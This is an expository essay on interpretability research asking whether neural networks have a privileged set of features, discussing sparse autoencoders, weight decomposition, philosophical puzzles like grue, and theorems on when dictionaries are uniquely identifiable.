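If activations alone are not enough, a method needs information about what the network does with them. A *transcoder* resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so its latents have to account for a step of computation. An *end-to-end SAE* learns to keep the network's final output unchanged when its reconstruction replaces the original activations. Its training therefore does not reward reconstructing patterns that no later layer uses.

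Neither method alone solves the coloured-shapes problem. Pair latents reconstruct the labeller's activations exactly, so they leave its output unchanged and satisfy the end-to-end objective. A transcoder between two layers that both have the factored structure can also learn pairs on both sides.

Training replacement layers to match a network's final output can produce inaccurate copies of the original layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced a small language model's four MLP layers, which process each token separately, with transcoders trained end to end. Transcoders trained with the original network's activations as input raised the prediction loss by as little as 0.18 when given those activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each received the errors of the ones before it. Accurate copies of the layers would have kept the loss low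 in both conditions.

Another approach penalises connections between features, using *attributions*, which are estimates of how much one feature contributes to another, usually computed from gradients. This penalty would favour the four-connection graph for both the labeller and the pricer. People who have tried training for sparse attributions report that it is brittle. Attributions can also be wrong, for example when a feature has pushed a later neuron so far that small changes in the feature no longer affect the neuron's output.

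### Decomposing the weights

The weights determine the whole computation, so some researchers decompose the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few components as possible. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, compares this to "unmerging" a network that someone had made by merging many specialist networks. Apollo Research, where the team worked at the time, reports that the method largely recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but that it needed a lot of tuning and mixed some mechanisms together. Goodfire, where several of the same people now work, says the earlier methods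 are too brittle and need too much computation for anything but toy models.

The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues works on a full, though small, language model. It first writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of a matrix reads the incoming activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A penalty limits how much of the matrix the pieces leave out.

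A helper network then estimates each piece's *causal importance* g for each token. A value of 0 means removing the piece should make no difference, and 1 means the piece is necessary. Training penalises the total importance, so that each token relies on few pieces. The helper has to take the surrounding text into account. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the second "bank" probably matters more to what follows "manager". A helper that processed each word separately would have to give both the same score.

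Next comes a test of whether the pieces with low importance really are dispensable. The method multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)q

where q can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between. The network's predictions should stay close to the original for every choice of q. Nobody can try every choice, so training uses random ones together with ones that an adversarial search selects to do as much damage as possible.

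A final penalty is slightly larger for one piece that matters on half of all tokens than for two pieces that each matter on a quarter. Without it, one piece could combine two unrelated jobs without increasing the total penalty.

Unimportant pieces must be harmless in any combination. Without this requirement, one could invent a separate piece for every training example and switch on only that piece when the example appears. The output would be perfect, but the pieces would form a lookup table, and we would learn nothing about the network from them.

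The same demand separates the labeller from the pricer. In the labeller, pieces that read single colours and shapes meet it, since on a red square the "blue" and "circle" pieces read 0 and can be on or off. Pair pieces fail because a "red square" piece would have to read 0 from each of the other three objects to be harmless on them. The vectors for a red square and a blue circle have the same sum as those for a red circle and a blue square, so the piece would then read 0 from a red square too. In the pricer, pair pieces pass, since a "red circle" piece that stays on for a red square adds at most 1 to a neuron that fires only above 1. On this example, at least, the method's objective can distinguish two networks that a single-layer SAE cannot.

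Identifying features under this view still requires data as well as weights. Causal importance is defined for particular inputs, and researchers name the pieces of the network based on the text that activates them. The weights of a classifier show how it separates two classes but not what the classes are.

### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model used an average of 205 per token. Some pieces work together in a way that resembles composition. In one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to verbs such as "is". The two interact to detect "it" followed by such a verb, without a separate piece for the combination.

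The researchers also claim that the method does not suffer from feature splitting. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the number in the main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a somewhat stricter count. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents at both sizes tested. In one comparison, 57 per cent of the latents in a smaller transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, against 2.7 per cent of the pieces in the smallest and largest weight decompositions. The stable count is good evidence against unlimited splitting, but the 2.7 per cent figure is weaker evidence because pieces from different runs generally matched poorly.

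The decomposition is far from exact. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. Keeping only the pieces marked as important raised it to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. A 20-step adversarial search, limited to supposedly dispensable pieces, changed the predictions by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, and a 320-step search changed them by 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, since many idle circuits each add a little noise and an adversary can select the noise that adds up. But they haven't settled how much robustness is enough. They also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is, which is awkward for a view that identifies the true features with the simplest account of the computation.

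They then tested whether the decomposition is unique by repeating it on the same model with different random seeds. For each piece, they found the closest match in another run by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The best matches averaged 0.48 for the directions that pieces write to and 0.52 for the directions they read from, compared with 0.13 for pieces before training. For whole pieces, which match only if both directions do, the average was 0.28.

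Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, agreed much better across runs. The type that handles one layer at a time scored 0.81, but only 0.44 when trained end to end. Agreement doesn't show that a method has found the model's features, since runs can also agree because they all pick up the same structure in the data. Disagreement is harder to explain if the true features are in the model's weights, because those weights were the same in every run.

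Training may have stopped before reaching the best decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues also consider it quite possible that a whole space of decompositions is equally good and equally faithful to the network. The weights could then still rule out some features, as they rule out pairs in the labeller, without determining a single list of features.

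## The view that no set of features is privileged

If several decompositions of the same weights are equally good, researchers can stop looking for the best one and use whichever suits their work, as the third view allows. Some people arrive at this view out of disappointment. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts how different teams mapped the same AI and got different results, how features that had looked precise turned out to be vague, and how researchers then abandoned the hope of "One True Technique". These failures don't establish the view, because a privileged set of features could exist and still be hard to find. Better arguments for the view concern how finely concepts divide, what logic can show about properties, and what people want a description for.

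### Dogs and greyhounds

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith asks how finely concepts should be divided. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and if "greyhound" is simple too, it is unclear whether one is simpler than the other. Smith also asks whether a network should have a separate feature for greyhounds or a variation on its feature for dogs. Smith does not accept that the world comes already divided into simple concepts for a network to represent.

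He argues against two assumptions that he thinks researchers relied on but seldom stated. The first is that all of a network's representations lie along directions, a claim he considers well supported for only some of them. The second is that each of these directions stands for a single property that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a long enough list of labelled directions would describe the network completely. Elhage and colleagues hoped to search such a list for deception.

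If there is no natural way to divide a network into features, there is no natural point at which to stop listing them. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find. An SAE can keep growing until it has one latent for every item in its training data, when it can reconstruct every item without explaining anything. If a network uses six components to represent three colours and three shapes, an SAE that is too large may instead learn a latent for each of the nine combinations. Smith compares such a catalogue to the mind of Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character with a photographic memory and no capacity for abstraction. Funes gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", so the names don't show which of two numbers is larger. He can't understand why this is the opposite of a number system.

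Someone who believes in true features can reply that the uncertainty lies in the English words. There may be no answer to whether "dog" is simple, but whether a layer has a direction that responds to all dogs is a factual question, and so is whether later layers treat greyhounds differently from other dogs. The network may well have both a dog feature and a greyhound feature, as Peng and colleagues' theory allows. On this view, an endless list of features is a flaw of the tool, which keeps splitting them. Smith's own example gives this reply some support. Saying that a dictionary with nine latents has gone wrong assumes that the six components are right in some sense, even if "true" is put in quotation marks, as Smith does.

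In the discussion below the essay, Smith said that if a network had a fixed set of features, a large enough or well enough tuned SAE should converge on it, perhaps with a visible change as its settings passed the right values. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. The broad latents that returned in some of Peng and colleagues' larger dictionaries come closest to such evidence.

The reply works less well against Smith's point about context. When he examined how small language models handle relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Over the whole data set, many of the same latents responded most strongly to something narrower, so it is unclear which of the two is the feature. Smith borrows Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use, and argues that a latent's meaning depends on what the network does with it, which can vary from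 circuit to circuit. Some variables may have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a network might have a counter, like the one a program needs to repeat a step ten times, but nobody would work out its purpose from the texts that activate it.

A network may also have knowledge that it doesn't represent in any one place. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a deep search through possible continuations rated that move higher. The program represents its decision somewhere, but the reasons are spread over the whole search. If language models have some knowledge of this kind, a catalogue of directions will be incomplete no matter how fine-grained it is.

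On this view, some descriptions are still better than others. Smith holds that functions give representations their meaning, so he is closer to the second view than to the third on what makes a feature real. He rejects the idea that the world fixes a list of concepts in advance.

Smith later decided that his essay had been too cautious, and wrote that a better title would have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. The objection he now considers fatal is a regress. If a network understands Arabic by activating an "Arabic" feature, one still has to explain how that feature recognises Arabic. It might respond to the alphabet or to grammar, and the label would be the same. The regress shows that a list of labelled features doesn't fully explain a network. It doesn't rule out a correct list, because someone who believes in true features can agree that circuits have to compute them. Smith finds it more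 defensible to believe in basic directions without claiming that people can interpret them, though he remains sceptical of that too.

In the same review, Smith says the view he attacked was extremely widespread and influential in 2024 and is much less so now, though he suspects his essay had little to do with the change. He thinks people now value SAEs more as tools for exploration than as a way to find a network's "ground truth" variables. This is one participant's impression of the field, and the older view still has defenders, such as Peng and colleagues with their atomic theory.

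### A third property of coloured shapes

"Dog" and "greyhound" differ in how much detail they give, but two descriptions can be equally detailed and equally short and still give different accounts of what the objects have in common.

Take two colours and two shapes. Write colour as c, with +1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape as s, with +1 for square and −1 for circle. Then define a third property, p, as c × s:

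| Object | Colour c | Shape s | Product p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Red circle | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue square | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product p is −1 when exactly one of "red" and "square" applies, a relation that logicians call *exclusive or*, or XOR. English has no everyday word for it, but a language could call red squares and blue circles "matched" and the other two objects "crossed". Since c × c and s × s are always 1, multiplying p by s gives back c, and multiplying p by c gives back s. Any two of the three properties therefore fix the third. Someone who grew up with the words "red" and "matched" could define a square as an object that is both or neither, and might find the English word "square" contrived. These three properties correspond to the only three ways to divide four objects into two pairs, and there is no logical reason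 to prefer any of them.

The geometry of a network's activations may support this view. In a combined code whose directions are at right angles and whose vectors have equal length, all objects are the same distance apart. Four such points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces. The rows of the table can serve as coordinates for the corners, with the red square at (1, 1, 1) and the red circle at (1, −1, −1). Any two corners differ in exactly two of the three coordinates, so the distance between them is √8. A neuron can read c, s or p equally well from this arrangement. Some rotations leave the tetrahedron looking the same but make the three axes change places, so the geometry doesn't distinguish p from c and s.

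In a factored code, an object's position is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and the third coordinate is missing. If the two colour vectors are as far apart as the two shape vectors, and the colour and shape axes are at right angles, the objects lie at the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). One straight line separates red from blue, and another separates squares from circles. But the matched objects sit at opposite corners, as do the crossed ones, so no straight line separates the two pairs. This is why no neuron reading Thorpe's semi-local code could select black circles and white triangles. A network that stored colour and the product would also place the objects at the corners of a square, but then no line would separate squares from circles. The flat arrangement therefore reflects a choice of two of the three properties, unlike the tetrahedron,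 which has a coordinate for each.

Multiplication turns one arrangement into the other. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* describes this as a twist in which the product of two feature dimensions adds a new axis at right angles to both. This lifts the four corners out of their plane, so that a flat surface can separate the diagonal pairs.

The arrangements also differ in how well a readout generalises to new combinations, even though colour is perfectly readable from both. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) explain a test for this in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*. One trains a linear decoder to distinguish two shapes using only red stimuli, then tests it on blue ones. The same test works for colour, with a decoder trained to distinguish red from blue using only squares. In the tetrahedron, red and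 blue squares differ equally in c and in p, so the decoder learns to read c + p. For circles, p is the opposite of c, so the sum is zero and the decoder performs at chance. In the flat, factored arrangement, the decoder reads c alone and classifies every circle correctly.

In this sense, a representation can privilege some properties over others that have the same logical standing. But the world or the task may not determine which properties are privileged. Fascianelli and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, 289 neurons in one and 262 in the other. On each trial, one of four pictures signalled whether the monkey should repeat its last choice or switch. A vertical grey rectangle and a yellow square both meant "stay", while a horizontal grey rectangle and a purple square both meant "shift", so the picture's shape and the rule were crossed in the same way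 as colour and shape. The two monkeys were equally accurate. But while the picture was on the screen, decoders for its shape generalised in the first monkey and decoders for the rule did not, and the reverse was true in the second.

This result gives the third view some support, since one task allowed two different choices of privileged property. But each animal's choice was a fact about its brain, and it affected behavior. When the researchers went back to the reaction times, they found a difference between the monkeys that matched the difference in geometry. Two animals are a small sample, but recurrent neural networks trained on the same task also varied, with fast learners resembling the first monkey and slower learners resembling the second.

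The privileged property can even be the product of two others. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed two macaques a colour followed by a shape. A reward followed blue with a square and green with a diamond, but not the other two pairings. The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons, with a new sample in each session. Early in training, decoders could read colour, shape and their product from the neurons sampled at that stage, as they could if the four pairings formed a tetrahedron. By the last stage, decoding of colour and shape had become worse, but decoding of the product had not. When the animals then learned the same rule with new stimuli, the old and new pairings lined up along a shared axis. The product was the property that predicted the reward for these animals, though it may sound artificial in English.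 Their behaviour suggested that they still used colour as a cue for how to treat the shape.

Language models fall between the two arrangements. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, set out to show that a model would not represent the XOR of two unrelated properties if that XOR was not useful to it. The test used statements about cities, of which half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Linear probes on one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, nevertheless detected the XOR of "Alice" and "not" almost perfectly. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the probe did no better than the 75 per cent accuracy possible from the two original properties alone, so the result depended on what the model had learned. In one informal attempt to repeat the finding with a different model and different text,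 the XOR probe also did no better than 75 per cent.

Probes often work on new kinds of input. For example, a probe for truth that Marks trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's. If XORs were as prominent as the original properties, probes would often fail on such inputs, as in the tetrahedron. They probably work because the product axis is short. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third most variable directions in the activations, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. Multiplying the tetrahedron's third coordinate by a number h between 0 and 1 shortens this axis. A colour decoder trained on squares then gives c(1 + h²) for squares and c(1 − h²) for circles. If h is one half, these are 1.25c and 0.75c, so the decoder still recognises the colour of circles, but by a smaller margin. A probe can still read the product well if there is little noise, so being readable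 doesn't show that a product is as prominent as the properties it combines.

### Grue and the ugly duckling

Philosophers have discussed properties like the product since Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

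"Grue" seems suspect because its definition mentions a date. Goodman responded by adding "bleen", whose definition swaps blue and green. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". The algebra is the same as for coloured shapes. Let g be +1 for green and −1 for blue, and let e be +1 for objects examined before the date and −1 for the rest. Then grue is g × e, and green is grue × e. All existing evidence has e = +1, just as the colour decoder was trained only on squares, so we can't use it to tell a property from its product with e.

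Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved a more general result in the 1960s that he named the *ugly duckling theorem*, after Andersen's fairy tale. Suppose that belonging to any group of objects counts as a property. Four objects form 16 groups, including the empty one. The red square and the red circle both belong to four of these groups, and so do the red square and the blue circle. For n objects, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. A duckling is then as similar to a swan as one swan is to another, unless some properties count for more than others, and logic alone doesn't determine which should. If each coloured shape is described by 16 binary digits, one for each group, any two shapes differ in eight places and are therefore equally far apart. Counting every property equally thus produces the tetrahedron again, while counting only colour and shape produces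 the square.

The philosopher David Lewis accepted that there are as many properties as groups of things, but held that a few of them are *natural*. Sharing a natural property makes things really alike, and the longer the definition another property needs in natural terms, the less natural it is. "Green" would then be more natural than "grue" whatever language one speaks. In his lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006), Jeff Speaks considers whether "grue" might be faulty because it is unnatural, because it refers to a time, or because it has to be defined.

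If Lewis is right, the symmetry between c, s and p is only logical. But "red" and "square" are far from the properties of fundamental physics, and it isn't obvious that either has a much shorter definition than some rival that a network might use instead. Naturalness can also affect a network's features only through its data and training.

W. V. Quine's essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) explained the preference for "green" without ranking properties by their metaphysical standing. People and animals are born with a sense of which things are similar, and creatures whose sense of similarity led them to false expectations were less likely to survive and breed. Training puts a similar pressure on a network, because grouping inputs by properties that don't help with new ones produces errors that force changes to the weights. This can explain why a network would learn colour instead of the product in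 a world where red things behave alike and "matched" things don't. Quine held that science replaces inborn groupings with better ones. He observed that colour dominates the human sense of similarity but matters little in physics. His account supports features that are privileged for a particular kind of creature in a particular environment, not a single set of true features for everyone. It also doesn't help with cases that training never separated, such as emeralds after Goodman's date.

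Goodman's own solution comes closest to the third view. He held that "green" is the right word to use because of its *entrenchment*, meaning people's past use of it in successful predictions, and that its rightness doesn't explain that use. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) argues that this doesn't solve the riddle either.

Some alignment researchers defend the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is closer to David Lewis's position. Their standard example is a gas. Its chaotic motion soon destroys almost all usable information about where each molecule started, and then only the energy, the number of particles and the volume help to predict its behaviour. They argue that any kind of mind observing the gas should therefore end up using those quantities. Critics object that an observer still has to decide which details to average over, and that today's networks may agree only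 because they all learn from photographs, text and code that people made.

For coloured shapes, the best reply to redescription appeals to causes. A factory might repaint a square or cut it into a circle. Repainting changes only c if the variables are colour and shape, and only p if they are shape and the product. Cutting changes only s in the first description, but both s and p in the second. Colour and shape are therefore the better variables for this factory, because each operation changes only one of them. The table of four objects contains no information about these operations, which is why its three columns look interchangeable. If one machine instead set the shape and another switched objects between "matched" and "crossed", the product would be a basic variable and colour would be derived. So some descriptions are better than others once we know how the objects came about. Whether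 a network's data contain enough information to reveal this is a separate question, and there are proofs that without further assumptions they may not.

### Eggs and cubes

Disputes about features are partly about what the word means. When researchers have to define "feature", they tend to say it means a basic variable of the algorithm a network runs. In everyday use, they mean a noticeable property of the input that the network represents, and that they can manipulate to change its behaviour in a sensible way. In much theoretical work, the features are given in advance, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. People who use the word in different senses can disagree about whether a latent is a "real" feature even if they agree about what is in the network.

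The first of these definitions is the strictest and the hardest to apply. Work on a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 gives 2, shows the difficulty. One layer receives sines and cosines and has to multiply them. Researchers tried every possible input and confirmed that the layer multiplies, but they couldn't say how. A later hypothesis was that it approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 with straight-line segments and subtracts the second from the first, which leaves xy. Further work found that the layer approximates a trigonometric integral. Even in a network small enough to test exhaustively, it took three attempts to find the variables of the computation. All three accounts agreed on what the layer produces, but the last was better because it explained how the neurons produce it.

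A further hypothetical example places features on a range instead of sorting them into true and false. Someone trains a vision-language model to name four kinds of object (blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes) and studies how one layer handles twenty images. The layer may have two important variables, redness and cubeness, which later layers use to choose the answer. One can also describe the layer with four features, one for each kind of object, or with twenty, one for each image.

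The three descriptions are like different ways of checking a computer program. Redness and cubeness correspond to the variables in its source code. The four kinds of object correspond to the classes into which a tester divides possible inputs, expecting the program to handle every input in a class the same way. The twenty images correspond to a complete list of inputs and outputs, which is a good check if the program will never receive any other input.

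Which set of features an SAE finds may depend on its size. Suppose that blue eggs tend to be furry and blue cubes slightly translucent, and that the layer also represents these properties. The four kinds of object no longer lie in one plane. A dictionary with only redness and cubeness latents loses the extra information, while one with a latent for each of the four kinds keeps more of it and needs only one active latent per image. An even larger dictionary could have a latent for each of the twenty images and reconstruct them all exactly.

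Each description is useful for some purposes. If the layer treats all red cubes alike but differently from red eggs, a researcher can test four cases instead of thousands of images. Even features for single memorised items are useful when the network has memorised something that can't be worked out from simpler parts, such as a celebrity's date of birth. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

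A description can still be wrong on this view. One that mentions redness but omits shape can't account for a network that labels one image "red egg" and another "red cube". One that groups furry cubes with eggs is wrong if the network calls them cubes. Descriptions that agree on all twenty images can still differ on the next one. For a green cube, the description with separate variables suggests that the network will still register a cube, whereas the list of four kinds has no entry for it. Running the network on a green cube would test that prediction. Similarly, a road map and a geological map of the same hills can both be accurate, and the user's purpose decides which to use, but either map is wrong if it puts a river in the wrong place.

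That is enough to distinguish the view from the claim that any set of features is acceptable, but it also brings the view closer to its rival. People who favour choosing features by purpose accept that a description that uses different features from the network will probably generalise differently. If the purpose is to predict the network's behaviour on untested inputs, the description needs the variables the network computes with. The choice is free only when two descriptions give the same predictions for every input and every intervention, and even then one of them may be too long to use.

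Smith distinguishes between two aims of safety research, finding examples of worrying behaviour and guaranteeing that there are none. A dictionary that reveals a case of a model deceiving someone is enough for the first aim, even if another dictionary would divide the same activity differently. But a guarantee that the model never deceives anyone also depends on what the dictionary leaves out.

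## What the data alone can determine

If a factory paints and cuts its objects separately, colour and shape are better variables than colour and the combination of colour and shape. But a researcher with a set of activation vectors is like someone who sees only the finished objects, not how they were made. How far the vectors determine the features is a mathematical question that researchers can answer before choosing a training loss. Features are *identifiable* if the data and stated assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as a different order or scale. For coloured shapes, identifiability depends mainly on whether the strengths of colour and shape vary separately.

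### Nine fixed sums

Take three colours with vectors c₁, c₂ and c₃, and three shapes with vectors s₁, s₂ and s₃. Suppose that the six vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A layer with a factored code represents the object with colour i and shape j as

xᵢⱼ = cᵢ + sⱼ

The nine sums are built from six components but span only five dimensions. In any weighted sum of the nine vectors, each object adds its weight once to a colour and once to a shape, so the total weight on colours always equals the total weight on shapes. This constraint removes one dimension. The vector c₁ has a total weight of 1 on colours and 0 on shapes, so no weighted sum of the objects equals it.

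The missing dimension reflects a freedom in the code. For any vector v,

cᵢ + sⱼ = (cᵢ + v) + (sⱼ − v)

Adding v to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all nine objects unchanged. In a layer with 512 neurons, v consists of 512 numbers that the data don't determine. If we keep the same grouping into colours and shapes, this is the only way to change the vectors without changing the objects. If other vectors c′ᵢ and s′ⱼ give the same nine sums, then c′ᵢ − cᵢ = sⱼ − s′ⱼ for every colour i and shape j. The left side doesn't depend on the shape and the right side doesn't depend on the colour, so both equal a constant vector v.

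Even with a factored code, therefore, the data determine only the differences between colours and the differences between shapes. They determine what changes when a red object becomes blue, but not which direction represents red. The directions for "red" and "blue" are opposite under one choice of v and at right angles under another, so the cosine similarity between them reflects the choice of v and gives no information about the layer.

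Setting v = −c₁ turns the vector for red into zero, so red needs no latent and five latents reconstruct all nine objects. An SAE can use one fewer, because its decoder adds a constant vector to every reconstruction. If that constant is the vector for a red square, the SAE needs only two latents that change red into another colour and two that change the square into another shape. A red square activates none of them, and a blue circle activates two. These four latents reconstruct all nine objects exactly, although none of them represents "red" or "square".

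### The additivity test

The data can still rule out a factored code. As in the layer that the labeller and the pricer shared, two shapes must differ by the same vector in every colour, because subtraction cancels the colour. For any two colours i and h and any two shapes j and l,

xᵢⱼ − xᵢₗ = xₕⱼ − xₕₗ

The four objects are the corners of a parallelogram. Conversely, if every such equation is true, each of the nine objects is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. We can use the vectors of the three squares as the colour vectors, and the differences between each red object and the red square as the shape vectors. We can therefore predict the remaining four objects from the three squares and the two other red objects. This makes the test demanding, and a combined code with nine directions at right angles fails it.

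The test also bears on the argument that colour, shape and their product are interchangeable. In the flat arrangement of two colours and two shapes, grouping the objects by colour and shape passes. Grouping them by colour and product fails, because changing the product moves the vector in opposite directions for the two colours. An object can still be described as "red" and "matched", but adding a vector for each word will not give the object's vector.

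Testing additivity requires all four corners of a parallelogram. If every object in the data is red or square, only five of the nine kinds of object remain, and a factored code can fit any five vectors. Passing the test does not rule out the combined description with nine latents, but it does show that the layer has a regularity that a list of nine separate items leaves out. Whether trained networks have this regularity has to be measured.

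### Strengths that vary

Features often come in degrees. A red may be pale or vivid, and an outline may be faint or sharp. Suppose that the layer represents an object as

a·cᵢ + b·sⱼ

where a and b are positive and vary independently. Red squares no longer share a single vector. They fill a flat wedge between the direction for red and the direction for square.

For example, in a room, the direction for red could run along the line where the floor meets one wall, the direction for square across the floor, and the direction for circle up that wall. Red squares then spread over the floor and red circles over the wall. The floor and the wall meet only along the line for red, so we can find red's direction even if no object in the data is purely red. In more dimensions, the planes of two wedges that share a colour still meet only along that colour's direction, provided that the directions for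 the colour and the two shapes are linearly independent. We can find a shape's direction in the same way from two wedges that share it.

The algebra shows what happened to the shift. Adding v to the colours and subtracting it from the shapes now gives

a(cᵢ + v) + b(sⱼ − v) = a·cᵢ + b·sⱼ + (a − b)v

which equals the original vector only if v is zero or a equals b. If the two strengths always rise and fall together, as they might when a whole image gets brighter, a equals b and the ambiguity returns. Only the lengths of the six vectors remain open when the strengths vary separately, since one can double c₁ and halve a. The combined code with nine latents also stops being exact, because a single latent along c₁ + s₁ covers only one line through the wedge of red squares.

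A colour that sometimes appears without a shape has a similar effect, even at fixed strengths. If the data contain c₁ alone, then c₁ + v must equal c₁, so v is zero. Every colour and shape shares the same v, so a single example of red alone determines all six vectors. A nonzero v is still possible if we add a seventh item, "no shape", which has vector −v and accompanies every lone colour. "Nosidewalk" plays the same role in the example by Peng and colleagues. The seven-item version reconstructs the data exactly, so the only reason to reject it is that it needs an extra item and an extra activation.

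### When a dictionary is unique

The wedge argument compares one factored code with another. Excluding every other dictionary takes a theorem, and Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved one for data of the form

y = A·a

Each sample is a vector y = Aa, where the m columns of the matrix A are the elements of the dictionary and the vector a has at most k nonzero entries. The central assumption, called the *spark condition*, is that two different vectors with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same y. This is equivalent to any 2k columns of A being linearly independent. If the condition holds and there are enough varied samples, any m elements that reconstruct the data exactly, with at most k active at a time, must be the original elements, apart from their order and scale.

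For coloured shapes, there are six elements (m = 6), and each object combines two of them (k = 2). Hillar and Sommer's result requires samples from all 15 possible pairs of elements. Three random samples of each pair, 45 in total, suffice with probability one. But the grid contains only nine of these pairs, because no object is both red and blue, or both square and circular.

In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) removed the need for every pair. They wanted to explain why many algorithms, trained on different collections of natural images, arrive at similar dictionaries of small striped patches. Their theorem requires a collection of co-active sets where every element belongs to the same number of sets, and the sets containing a given element share no other element. The grid meets both conditions, since each colour and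 each shape belongs to three pairs, and the three pairs with red, for example, share only red.

The theorem has two further conditions. Any two colours and two shapes together must be linearly independent, although the three colours may lie in one plane, as they might if the network represented hue as a circle. Each pair must also occur with more than 15 different ratios of colour strength to shape strength, so 16 suitable samples of each pair, 144 in total, are enough. At fixed strengths each pair has only one ratio, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the shift shows that uniqueness fails in this case. With noisy data, the error in the recovered dictionary grows in proportion to the noise. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that their conditions are sufficient but leave open which are necessary.

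Both theorems assume that the dictionary's size and the sparsity are known. Some limit on size is needed, if only to exclude a dictionary with one element per sample. Garfinkle and Hillar also consider dictionaries that are somewhat too large. Their formula guarantees that a dictionary of seven elements contains at least four of the six components and that one of eight contains at least two, but it gives no guarantee for nine.

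For this grid, without noise, a direct count gives a stronger result. With enough samples, a dictionary needs two elements in the plane of each of the nine wedges. An element along a component can be used for three wedges, while an element in any other direction can be used for at most one. A dictionary without red therefore needs three elements in its place. These could be a "red" for squares, a "red" for circles and a "red" for triangles, each tilted slightly away from its shape. In general, a dictionary that lacks q of the six components needs at least 6 + 2q elements, so one that lacks all six needs at least 18.

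With eight latents and at most two active, the data don't determine whether to use one "red" latent and leave two latents unused, or to use three "red" latents, each paired with one shape. The second option looks much like feature splitting, even though the underlying code is factored and the reconstruction is perfect.

Garfinkle and Hillar extend their guarantee to dictionaries that minimise the total number of active elements, without a fixed limit for each sample, but they still need a bound on the dictionary's size. Peng and colleagues let both the number of active elements and the dictionary's size vary. Under their assumptions, no dictionary that reproduces the data exactly has a lower maximum number of active elements than the atomic one, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many elements. Their theorem requires every combination of K atoms to occur with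 varied strengths, so it doesn't apply to the grid. The result can't be extended to a grid with fixed strengths, because nine combination features describe each object there with one active feature instead of two.

Even a unique answer may be hard to find. Hillar and Sommer leave open whether a learning algorithm will find it, and checking the spark condition for a large dictionary is computationally intractable in general.

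### Independence without linearity

Instead of relying on sparsity, one can look for factors that vary independently, as colour and shape do if an object's colour doesn't depend on its shape. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each of its variables follows one such factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find these factors from the observations alone without further assumptions about both the method and the data.

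Two independent variables with the same bell-shaped distribution show why. Their values form a round cloud of points, which has no preferred axes. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each new variable mixes both old ones, but the new variables are also independent and have the same distribution. For any process that generates images from the old variables, another process generates exactly the same images from the new ones by first turning the axes back. A method that uses only the images gives the same answer for both processes, so it must be wrong about at least one. The theorem covers other continuous distributions too, because we can stretch each variable into a bell curve, rotate the cloud and then undo the stretching.

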